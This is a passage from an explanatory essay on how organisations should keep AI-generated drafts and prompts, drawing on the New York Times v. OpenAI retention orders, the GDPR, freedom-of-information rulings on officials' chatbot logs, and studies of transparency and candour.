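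Suppose the first draft had also included a statement that the household failed to declare $300 a month, because the model misclassified a birthday gift on a bank statement as wages. The caseworker deletes the statement, and the applicant never learns of it. If the city archives the draft, it keeps an accusation of benefit fraud against a named person. Somebody who searches the archive for that surname two years later could mistake the accusation for a finding.

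An auditor would very much want to know that the model invents undeclared income, but doesn't need to know whom the model attributed it to. The city could reduce the danger by storing the draft outside the case file and labelling it as rejected AI text.

### Chats that users had deleted

For several months in 2025, a court made OpenAI break its promise to purge deleted ChatGPT chats within 30 days.

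The *New York Times* and the other publishers suing OpenAI wanted chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They argued that people who used it to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete their chats, so the surviving chats would understate the copying. In January 2025, Judge Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set them aside without a court order. On May 13, Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

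The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and ordinary API traffic, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI had never stored. If the caseworker had written the refusal letter in a private account that June and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have kept the prompts and both drafts.

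OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge to cancel the order. It argued that it already had tens of billions of chats for the publishers to sample, and that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the material was irrelevant to their claims. It also argued that nobody had produced evidence of users deleting chats to hide wrongdoing, and that the order forced it to break its promises to people who had typed in household budgets, wedding vows and trade secrets.

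If people delete infringing chats more often than other chats, a sample of the retained chats will be biased however large the archive is, so the archive's size doesn't refute the publishers' argument. Testing for this bias required comparing some deleted chats with some retained ones. Wang asked for proposals to do that, and in late May she approved OpenAI's method but left the order in force. OpenAI had a better argument about its API, because customers there can't select single exchanges to delete. The theory that users delete chats to hide infringement therefore didn't fit them, yet the order still applied.

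Wang assured the company that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. He said it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

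The two sides later agreed that, from September 26, 2025, OpenAI would no longer have a general duty to save newly deleted chats. Their agreement, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), requires OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep saving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the publishers listed, wherever the users are. In October 2025, the company said that only a small legal and security team could open the saved chats, and that it would not give them to the publishers or the court "at this time".

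### Twenty million chats, then 88 million more

The publishers also wanted to read chats. They first asked for 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and hand it over. She later ordered OpenAI to give the same chats to a second group of plaintiffs, who are suing as a class.

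OpenAI had offered to search the sample for text from the publishers' articles and hand over only the matches. If the 99.994% figure also held for the sample, at most about 1,200 chats would have been relevant, and OpenAI could have withheld the rest. But a search for quotations would miss chats that quote no article but could still help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers.

Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The law firm Jones Walker explains that he accepted users' privacy interests as "sincere" but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and the court's existing confidentiality order protected them. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

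That reasoning applies to the person who typed the prompt, but not to the benefits applicant, who submitted a form to the city and never agreed to send anything to OpenAI, or to the landlord named on the form.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She told the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details, according to an excerpt published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied with the order for 20 million logs, using controls meant to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant chats. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main copyright claims, according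 to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

OpenAI's deletion promise had an exception for material that the law required the company to keep. Few users can have expected somebody else's lawsuit to trigger it, and by then they could not take back the private information they had typed in. The Decoder reported that some companies saw the court order as a possible breach of contract by OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison expected paying API customers to consider providers whose retention terms a court hadn't overridden.

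A retention rule is fairer if staff know about it in advance, because they can leave out personal details. A caseworker who knew the city would keep every prompt for a year could type "the applicant" instead of a name and paste in the income figure instead of uploading the whole form. The city could also choose which drafts to keep, whereas the May order covered everything from wedding vows to program code. The dispute is therefore a better argument against imposing retention late and on everything than against keeping selected work drafts under a published rule.

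### What the GDPR allows

The stipulation gives no reason for exempting European chats, but European law makes such retention harder to justify. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in a similar form, covers personal data in drafts as well as final documents. The table shows how the GDPR's main rules would apply to the refusal letter if the city were in the EU.

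| Rule | What it requires | Effect on the benefits drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | Hold only the personal data that the purpose needs | The office may keep a draft for audit, but hardly needs a second copy of the form |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Keep people identifiable no longer than the purpose needs | The office must name a purpose, such as appeals, and delete or anonymise the drafts when it ends |
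| Erasure, Article 17(1) | Delete data on request in certain cases, including when the purpose no longer needs it | After the appeal period, the applicant could ask the office to delete the false claim about wages |
| Exceptions, Article 17(3) | No duty to erase data needed for a legal duty, a public task or legal claims, among other grounds | The office may refuse while archives law requires the draft or an appeal is under way |

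The GDPR doesn't set a fixed number of days for keeping personal data. An office that kept 1,000 drafts for a year to measure how many errors its staff catch would have a definite purpose and an end date, unlike one that kept every draft indefinitely in case it proved useful. The purpose also limits how many drafts the office can keep. If 1,000 are enough for the audit, the office can't use the audit to justify keeping 50,000.

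Article 5 also requires organisations to take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose it is used for. The invented wages are wrong about the household, but the draft is still an accurate record of what the model wrote. The office could reasonably defend keeping it for an audit of the model, but not in a file that staff consult when the family next applies.

The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify by itself. A company might instead rely on the exception for legal claims, but it would have to show that it needs the particular data for those claims, which is difficult when nearly all the chats are irrelevant. In its published answers about the May order, OpenAI said that it had to follow the law but did not say whether complying broke the GDPR. The later exemption for European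 chats did not settle that question.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR also gives people a reason to want working materials kept. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company might satisfy the duty by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claimed that the explanation would expose trade secrets, it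 had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

Suppose the city let a model decide applications alone, and the model refused a household earning $2,250 because it used a limit of $2,100. If the city had deleted the prompt and output, it could describe only the correct rule, under which the household qualified. Rerunning the model might produce the correct limit and conceal the mistake. To explain the refusal, the city would need the income figure, the instructions, the model version and the output that stated the limit, but not three alternative versions of the opening paragraph.

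The ruling does not expressly require organisations to keep these things, but an earlier case, *Rijkeboer* (2009), suggests that automatic deletion is a poor excuse for not having them. A man asked the city of Rotterdam who had received his personal data over the previous two years, but the city had automatically erased those records after one year. The Court of Justice held that keeping this information for only one year, while keeping the basic data much longer, did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. The case concerned recipients of data under an older law, but by analogy, a city would struggle to defend keeping refusal letters for six years and the basis for automated refusals for only 30 days.

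The right doesn't cover the original refusal letter, because a caseworker made the decision and the model only worded the letter. Whether the right applies depends on what people do in practice. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. If caseworkers nearly always followed a model's finding on eligibility, an applicant could argue that the decision was automated, and comparing the drafts with the letters would provide good evidence of whether it was.

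An applicant may also be able to see personal data in a draft without proving that a machine decided anything. In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice considered internal notes in which Dutch immigration officers explained their draft decisions. It held that applicants had a right to the personal data in the notes, but not to the legal analysis. Under that approach, the applicant could ask for the claim about undeclared wages, if the city still had it.

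### Removing names and other details

Deleting names from drafts protects people less than it seems to. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. *New York Times* reporters soon identified one user, Thelma Arnold of Georgia, from searches about her town and relatives. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight film ratings with approximate dates, two of them possibly wrong, were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers in a Netflix dataset.

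A few ordinary facts can do the same in a benefits file. Imagine a city of 40,000 households, where one in 20 has three children, one in 25 pays about the same rent as the applicant and one in 100 includes somebody on dialysis. If these facts are independent, the expected number of households matching all three is:

40,000 ÷ (20 × 25 × 100) = 0.8

A neighbour who read the draft could probably work out whose it was. Language models make this kind of inference easy. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's first guess at Reddit users' personal details, such as location and income, was right about 85% of the time, and that standard anonymising tools gave little protection. Such details narrow the search for a person's name, though they don't reveal it, and models have improved greatly since then.

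Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* cites the history of re-identification to dismiss as "nonsense" both protections Wang relied on, the removal of names and the confidentiality order. The article is right that removing names is not a complete solution, but it is too harsh on the confidentiality order. The ChatGPT logs went to a limited group of lawyers and consultants who risk penalties if they misuse them, whereas AOL's searches were open to everyone. Removing names works best when combined with limits on who can read the text.

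Redaction can also remove too much. In January 2026, Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions in the 20 million chats "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). In the benefits drafts, software that blacked out every figure would destroy the evidence of the wrong income limit. The city would do better to replace names and addresses with a case code, keep the income and the limit, and remove medical details that the letter didn't use. It should still treat the redacted drafts as personal data, because its own staff could match the code to the case file.

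### Encryption and zero data retention

The city could encrypt its drafts so that reading them requires a key, then give half of the key to an auditor and half to its data protection officer. A thief who copied the archive could not read it, and neither could a curious manager. When the retention period ended, the city could destroy every copy of the key, which would make even forgotten backups unreadable.

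A court could still order the key holders to unlock the files. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was developing client-side encryption, under which even OpenAI couldn't read a user's messages. That would protect users against an order like Wang's much better than a promise of deletion. But if only the caseworker had the key, an auditor or the applicant would again depend on the caseworker's cooperation.

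The 2025 order did not cover prompts from customers with zero data retention. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reported that organisations were rushing to adopt it, partly because employees with personal accounts might have unknowingly put their employers' information under a legal hold. If nobody else saves the exchange, zero retention also erases the evidence of the wrong limit. But it applies only to the provider, so the city could use it and still save selected drafts in its own system. One organisation would then hold the applicant's data instead of two.

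### When the log watches the employee

A full archive of prompts would let a manager see which caseworkers ask for help with simple letters and who was working at 11 at night. European law permits this kind of monitoring within limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his right to privacy, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had warned him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

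*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 57% of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI. The figure doesn't show that logging is the reason, since people may also fear looking lazy or breaking a ban.

In a field experiment for *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the economist David Almog hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Workers followed the recommendations less often, and were less accurate, when an evaluator who could influence their next contract would see how much they relied on the AI. They feared that heavy reliance would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The result suggests that staff change how they use AI when someone with power over their jobs can see a record of it. However, the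 experiment involved short contracts rather than years of office work, and the evaluator saw a measure of reliance, not private prompts.

If caseworkers responded to logging by switching to private ChatGPT accounts, the city would lose the drafts and could no longer protect the applicant's data. The city could make that less likely by telling staff what it saves, barring managers from using the archive to rate individuals, and recording every search of it. An auditor can measure how many errors the whole office catches without knowing who wrote each letter. In an office of three caseworkers, though, colleagues might recognise each other's prompts from the style alone.

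## Public access to officials' drafts and the worry about candour

A caseworker might accept an auditor reading the office's prompts but still dread seeing them in a newspaper. Keeping a draft doesn't make it public. In the United States, anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the states have similar laws for their own public bodies. But these laws also let officials withhold some records, and drafts are among the easiest to withhold.

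The usual justification for withholding drafts is that officials who expect the public to read them will write less frankly and make worse decisions. This expectation also affects retention, because officials who think every saved prompt will become public have a reason not to save any.

### Which drafts an agency can withhold

FOIA's fifth exemption lets agencies withhold internal documents that they could also withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. These include documents covered by the *deliberative process privilege*, which protects advice and drafts that came before a decision.

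In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court described the two conditions for this privilege. A document must be *predecisional*, meaning the agency produced it before its final decision on the matter, and *deliberative*, meaning the agency prepared it to help form its position.

The case concerned a proposed rule on industrial cooling systems, which can trap fish as they draw in water. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to consult two wildlife agencies about the danger to protected species. In December 2013, the agencies' staff drafted opinions concluding that the rule would probably endanger some of those species. Senior officials neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the EPA. The EPA then changed its rule, and the wildlife agencies cleared the new version in 2014.

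The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the 2013 drafts because, it argued, they were the agencies' last word on the earlier rule and had led the EPA to change it. The justices ruled against the group, seven to two. A draft is final if the agency treats it as its settled view, not just because nothing follows it, since some proposals are dropped. The Department of Justice's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* advises agencies to look at a document's legal consequences rather than its practical ones. The two dissenters agreed that a "draft of a draft" is normally exempt but weren't convinced that these documents were so preliminary.

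An AI draft that an official rejected is therefore a strong candidate for the privilege, even if reading it changed the official's mind. But the privilege has limits:

- Purely factual material is usually outside it. The Social Security Administration treats facts as privileged only if they are inseparable from the deliberation, or if releasing them would expose it.
- It expires. The statute, quoted in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 5*, removes the privilege from records created at least 25 years before the request.
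- It is optional. An exemption allows an agency to refuse access but doesn't forbid release, as the Department of Justice's *The Deliberative Privilege* explained in 1979. Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee some harm to an interest that the exemption protects before it can withhold a record.

The privilege continues after the agency has made its decision and ends only when the draft is 25 years old, so a draft from 2026 could stay secret until 2051. The 25-year limit will help few people who want AI drafts, because agencies can destroy most of them long before then.

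Suppose again that the caseworker works for a federal agency, and a journalist asks for the two drafts of the refusal letter with the household's details removed. The caseworker decided to refuse the application before asking for a letter, so the drafts arguably explain a decision rather than help anyone reach one. The agency could reply that it was still deciding what to tell the applicant. It would have a stronger case for withholding if the caseworker had asked the model whether the household qualified.

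Facts are easier to separate from deliberation in some of the working materials than in others. The date, the model version and the published income limit are facts. The sentence that wrongly gives the limit as $2,100 is also a statement of fact, but releasing it would show what the caseworker changed. An auditor would want to see that change, but the agency could argue that it reveals the deliberation.

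### Does a chatbot exchange qualify?

The Supreme Court has based the privilege on the "obvious realization" that officials won't speak candidly to one another if each remark could become front-page news. Unlike an official, a chatbot won't give blander advice after a newspaper prints one of its answers.

The media lawyer Steve Zansberg argues for access in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). Zansberg says courts should treat chatbot exchanges as they treated emails and text messages, by asking whether the exchange is a public record and, if so, whether the government has proved that an exemption applies. In a summary posted at Reason, he concludes that existing legal principles strongly support disclosure when an exchange relates to official functions.

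Zansberg also argues that a chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, the training data and the program, so the public is entitled to know about all of them, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to form a policy. But a city that uses ChatGPT can't release the training data, because it has no copy. The comparison with human advisers is also consistent with the privilege, since a citizen may have a right to know who advised the mayor but no right to read the advice.

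The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) takes the opposing view. Josh Wood had asked Louisville's city government for the ChatGPT histories of the mayor's staff, and the city refused. The attorney general's office, which decides such appeals before they reach a court, upheld the refusal. It compared prompts to the outlines and doodles on an official's yellow notepad, which Kentucky law exempts as notes. Wood objected that typing into ChatGPT is a conversation with an outsider, but the office considered ChatGPT a software tool.

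Even if a judge accepted Wood's objection, federal law would present a further obstacle. Exemption 5 covers only documents within or between agencies, but courts treat some outside consultants as insiders. According to a Department of Justice guide, consultants have qualified when they worked much like employees, while outsiders pursuing their own interests often haven't. An agency could therefore argue for withholding its chats whether the judge saw the chatbot as a tool or as an adviser. That argument might be weaker if an official had asked ChatGPT which AI company to hire, because OpenAI would have an interest in the answer.

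The notepad comparison suits prompts better than outputs, as it does under the federal records rules, but here the reason is candour. A caseworker who types "can we refuse this without an interview?" reveals uncertainty, and might not ask if the question could appear in the news. A draft letter that the model writes in reply doesn't need this protection, except where it repeats something revealing from the prompt. An agency could black out those passages and release the rest.

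Kentucky's decision protects outputs for a different reason. Louisville's policy requires a person to review everything ChatGPT produces, so the attorney general's office treated every output as a preliminary draft. The office did not examine whether staff had followed the policy, so an output pasted unread into an official letter would apparently still count as a draft. In a footnote, the office left open the possibility that some outputs record a final action. *“Preliminary” by Policy?*, a commentary in the Kentucky Law Journal, considers the decision legally sound but stresses that it depends on Louisville's policy.

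This reasoning is least convincing when officials barely changed the draft. Kingsland's council, for example, passed an AI-written policy after changing only the contact details. The final text of such a policy is public, so releasing the draft would reveal almost no opinion that readers couldn't already see. Withholding it would mainly conceal how much of the policy a model wrote.

### How requests for prompts have fared

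The results so far depend heavily on where the request was made.

| Whose chats | Result | Reasons given for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| City staff in Bellingham and Everett, Washington | Released | Some redactions, including sensitive code and police work |
| Texas Department of Transportation staff | Numerous chats released | None reported |
| UK technology secretary Peter Kyle | Prompts released in March 2025 | None reported |
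| Louisville mayor's office | Refused; the attorney general agreed in November 2025 | Notes and preliminary drafts |
| Pennsylvania state employees | Mostly refused; the state's records office largely agreed in February 2026 | Personal working papers and deliberations before a decision |
| US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | More than 100 documents withheld | Deliberative process and presidential communications |
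| Mayor of Colorado Springs | Refused | Work product for elected officials and deliberative process |

The Washington releases produced the best evidence that prompts can reveal something a final document does not show. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) describes how a city employee used ChatGPT in 2025 to write the requirements for new billing software. The employee asked for requirements that would favour VertexOne over another company, Origin SmartCity, and later asked ChatGPT to tailor a requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so".

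ChatGPT wrote a sentence as asked, and it appeared word for word in the city's list of requirements. At least 16 of the 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's output exactly. VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract with a bid about $1 million higher than Origin's. After the reporters asked for comment, the city started an independent investigation.

The chats don't prove that the wording decided the contract. Staff had already seen demonstrations from both companies and, according to the employee, strongly preferred VertexOne. The selection committee gave VertexOne 275 points and Origin 190, so VertexOne might have won under neutral requirements. But the excluding sentence looks like an ordinary technical condition, and a procurement fraud lawyer told KNKX that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower.

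Other chats reflected better on the staff. OPB reported that an Everett employee had asked ChatGPT to summarise 29 public comments on the city's development plan. The summary included "significant concerns" about rapid growth, but the employee reread the comments, found that they mostly supported more housing, and told ChatGPT so. A mayor's letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation was more ambiguous. Zansberg writes that half of it came verbatim from ChatGPT, but OPB originally reported that about half the sentences matched fully or partially.

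Washington's law also exempts drafts, but in a 1994 case about animal research at the University of Washington, the state's supreme court held that the exemption ends once the agency puts the policy into effect. That probably explains some of the difference from Kentucky, where the attorney general's office considers a first draft exempt even after the city has adopted a later one. Washington's rule protects officials while they are deciding and lets the public check afterwards how they decided.

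The broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen Pennsylvania state agencies for ChatGPT logs. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that WITF received one chat from the state's trial of the tool, in which an employee asked for a summary of an article on zoning reform and whether other states had succeeded with similar ideas. The governor's housing plan later used similar language. The administration replied that the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan. The overlap is weak evidence that it did, because housing campaigners commonly propose the same reforms.

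Pennsylvania lets staff use generative AI only for drafts that an employee then reviews. WPSU points out that if staff follow this policy, most of their AI use could be exempt from public disclosure. A media lawyer it interviewed, Melissa Melewsky, stressed that each chat is still presumed public until an agency proves otherwise.

HUD's refusal concerns more consequential prompts. The campaign group Democracy Forward wanted to know how officials from DOGE, the cost-cutting body behind the Veterans Affairs contract program, had used AI to choose which housing regulations to change or repeal. The group's *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used* announced a lawsuit over unanswered requests to HUD and the State Department. Harper, who campaigns against government secrecy, reports in *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy* that HUD withheld prompts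 and what it called "deliberative AI input". Harper fears that officials could use this approach to hide almost any policy involving AI.

HUD did release an email from an official, Scott Langmack, about a spreadsheet of regulations. Langmack called the spreadsheet "the system's thorough analysis" and explained that it identifies clauses to eliminate, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. The group infers that the system involved AI. Without the prompts, a reader can't tell what the system was told to look for.

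Whether the privilege should cover those prompts depends on what officials did with them. An official who asks a chatbot for ideas about one regulation is deliberating, but one who writes criteria and has a model apply them to thousands of regulations may be carrying out a policy the agency has already settled on. The privilege does not cover carrying out settled policy. HUD could answer that the model's recommendations had no legal effect until somebody acted on them, and *Sierra Club* supports that answer.

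Zansberg wrote in September 2026 that no court had published a decision applying FOIA or a state records law to officials' chatbot conversations. None appears to have done so by early December. The rulings from Kentucky and Pennsylvania came from administrative offices, and courts can overturn them.

Kyle's case in Britain didn't produce a court ruling either. Shaw (2025), in *You can FOI (Freedom of Information) ChatGPT now*, suggests that the government may have accidentally set a precedent by giving the prompts to *New Scientist*. Any such precedent is informal, because one department's decision to release doesn't bind another. British law has exemptions for policy-making and frank advice, but officials must usually release the material if the public interest in disclosure is at least as strong as the public interest in secrecy. The journalism scholar Tom Felle, whose article *Why a journalist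 could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* appears on johansen.se, wants more oversight of officials' AI use but also thinks they need room to explore ideas without every query ending up on a front page.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Supreme Court treated the harm to candour as obvious and cited no measurements of it. Some measurements exist, and the best come from the committee that sets US interest rates.

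Staff at the Federal Reserve had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee for years to help them write the minutes. Most members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read their exact words.

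In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the meetings that Greenspan chaired from 1987 to 2006. They counted members' statements, questions and references to numbers. With a program that sorts words into topics, they also measured how many topics each member covered and how closely members followed Greenspan's choice of topics.

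After 1993, meetings became more scripted and members interacted less. But a change over time could have other causes, such as a different economy. The researchers therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, expecting newcomers to care more about publication because they still had reputations to build. Suppose newcomers' questions fell from ten per meeting to six, while veterans' fell from ten to eight. The extra effect on newcomers would be:

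(6 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −2

These figures are invented, but the method, called difference-in-differences, is the one they used. It removes any change that affected both groups equally, but not one that affected newcomers more for some other reason.

The researchers found two opposite effects. When members discussed the state of the economy, newcomers brought in more data and covered more subjects, which suggests that they prepared better. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, newcomers took less part in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to the subjects Greenspan talked about. An earlier study of the same change, by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), also found that members became less willing to disagree openly with Greenspan's proposals.

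To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how often members later took up subjects that another member had raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss of open debate. This is reasonable evidence that newcomers had more useful things to say, but it doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates, since members can also take up bad ideas.

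### Did freedom of information chill British advice?

Britain's Freedom of Information Act came fully into force in 2005, and former ministers and senior civil servants have often complained that it made officials afraid to write things down. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover tested this complaint in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), mainly by interviewing officials. They found little evidence that the Act had made advice less frank or records thinner. Some officials thought that if somebody challenged a decision, having no record of it could be worse than having to release one.

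A companion study of English local government found some signs of a chilling effect, mostly around politically sensitive matters. In 2012, the House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Act and heard strong warnings from former senior officials, but could not be certain that the effect existed.

These studies are weaker evidence than the Federal Reserve's transcripts. Officials who had stopped writing things down had good reason not to admit it, and researchers couldn't count memos that were never written. Where records did get thinner, the cause might have been email, fear of leaks or a prime minister who preferred informal meetings. The Act also let departments withhold much of their policy advice. The findings suggest that a law with such exemptions does little harm to candour, but they can't show what would happen if every draft became public.

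### From meetings to prompts

Some of what happened at the Federal Reserve has no counterpart when a caseworker types alone. When newcomers stayed close to Greenspan's subjects, the committee didn't hear their disagreement. A caseworker using a chatbot has no chairman to agree with, and if the caseworker decides not to ask a question, no colleague misses hearing an argument.

But the loss of questions could be worse with chatbots. Committee members already had some reason to be careful before 1993 because they spoke in front of colleagues, while people often ask chatbots what they would be embarrassed to ask anyone else. If a new caseworker doesn't know how to treat a student's income and is afraid to type the question, the office might send out a wrong decision. The benefit might carry over too, since a caseworker who expects someone to read the exchange may check the model's answer more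 carefully.

Prompts are also easier to hide than speeches. Committee members could talk privately before a meeting, but they still had to speak at the meeting itself. An official can keep prompts out of the records by using a private account or not logging in. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told OPB that her own ChatGPT conversations were missing from the city's release because they weren't saved when she used it without logging in. She described that work as transitory and said she now logs in. There is no sign that she was avoiding disclosure, but an official who wanted to could do the same.

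The length of the delay also matters. The Federal Reserve waits five years before it publishes a transcript, when most of the decisions are no longer current. A records request can make a prompt public within weeks, while the official is still working on the same policy and the applicant may still be appealing.

The Federal Reserve study also can't separate the effect of keeping a record of what members said from the effect of publishing it. The transcripts had existed all along, but members learned of them at about the same time as they learned that the public would see them. An archive open only to auditors might affect candour less, but it could still have some effect, since a single evaluator was enough to change how the remote workers in Almog's experiment used AI.

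A county with several benefits offices could test this by telling some offices, chosen at random, that only auditors would read their prompts, and telling the rest that the public could request them. If staff in the second group asked fewer questions, used the approved tool less or sent out more wrong decisions, the county would have evidence of the harm that agencies now mostly assume.

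## Retention rules compared

An archive that only auditors can open still needs a rule about what goes into it and how long it stays there. An organisation or a legislature could adopt any of these six:

- Keep everything.
- Keep the first AI draft and the final document.
- Keep whatever influenced the decision.
- Keep a random sample.
- Keep only metadata (such as the time, the user and the model version) and hashes.
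- Keep everything briefly, then longer if a complaint or incident occurs.

The benefits letter is a hard test for retention rules because the caseworker removed the incorrect $2,100 income limit before anyone outside the office could see it.

### The benefits letter under each rule

If the city kept everything, an auditor would find the wrong limit in both drafts, and nobody would have to decide what mattered. Storing the text costs very little, but lawyers might have to search it, and the applicant's uploaded form would stay in the archive too. Washington's state archivists reject the rule of keeping everything, and European data protection law makes it hard to defend.

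Keeping the first AI draft and the final letter would also preserve the error, while storing less personal data. California requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, a rule that the state's main officers' association opposed. But the rule can hide an error that the model introduces in a later draft, as in the traffic stop where it attributed the passenger's remark to the driver.

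A rule to keep whatever influenced the decision would preserve the wrong limit only because it was in the second draft, which supplied most of the letter's words. The rule can lose the worst drafts, because a draft that the caseworker abandoned would not have influenced the decision. Staff would also have to classify the materials for each letter. If that took 30 seconds per letter, an office that sends 50,000 letters a year would spend about 417 hours a year on it.

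An organisation can avoid most of those judgements by deciding in advance which tasks require AI material to be kept. For example, NARA suggests that an agency might require staff who answer freedom of information requests to file any prompts they used to search for records. The agency may later need those prompts to describe the search in a formal declaration.

A random sample suits an audit of the whole office. To measure the share of errors that staff catch to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about this many flawed drafts:

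1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

The two 0.5s come from assuming that staff catch half the errors, the rate that requires the largest sample. If 6% of drafts contain an error, the office has to keep about 1,600 drafts to get 96 flawed ones. A reviewer reading 50 an hour could finish in 32 hours. But 1,600 is only 3.2% of 50,000 letters, so if an applicant appealed, the office would almost certainly have deleted the draft of their letter. Applicants' lawyers have the most reason to oppose this rule.

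Metadata and hashes take little storage and contain little personal data. Neither would reveal the wrong limit, though a hash could confirm that a copy of the draft found elsewhere was genuine. EFF criticised Axon's police software for keeping this kind of log but not the drafts.

The city could add a field to the log for the income limit stated in each draft. That would catch this error but not unforeseen ones, such as the invented $300 of undeclared wages. Hashing a sensitive figure by itself would not hide it, because a program could hash every whole-dollar income up to $10,000 in under a second and look for the match.

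Ezell and colleagues recommend the last rule for AI agents. Developers would store complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an incident needed investigation. They could keep logs longer from the start where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps people make financial decisions. In the benefits office, 30 days would be too short for an applicant who appealed after ten weeks, but six months would be enough. Somebody would still have to recognise the appeal as a reason to stop the deletion, and that person might be the caseworker whose work the applicant is challenging.

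| Rule | Could an auditor find the $2,100 limit later? | Personal data that remains, besides the letter and case file | Who must make a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Yes | Both drafts, the prompts and the uploaded form | Nobody |
| First AI draft and final | Yes, because the error was in the first draft | The household's details in that draft | Nobody, once the software has a definition of "first draft" |
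| Whatever influenced the decision | Probably, if the caseworker saves the second draft | The household's details in that draft | The caseworker, for every letter |
| Random sample of 3.2% | Only if the sample includes this letter | Full materials for about one household in 31 | The auditor, when setting the sample size |
| Metadata and hashes | No, unless the log has a field for the limit | A case number and the caseworker's identity | Whoever chooses the fields |
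| Everything for six months, then longer after a complaint | Yes for six months; after that, only if somebody extended the period | Everything, until the six months or the dispute ends | Whoever receives the complaint |

### What the Army and the Interior Department require

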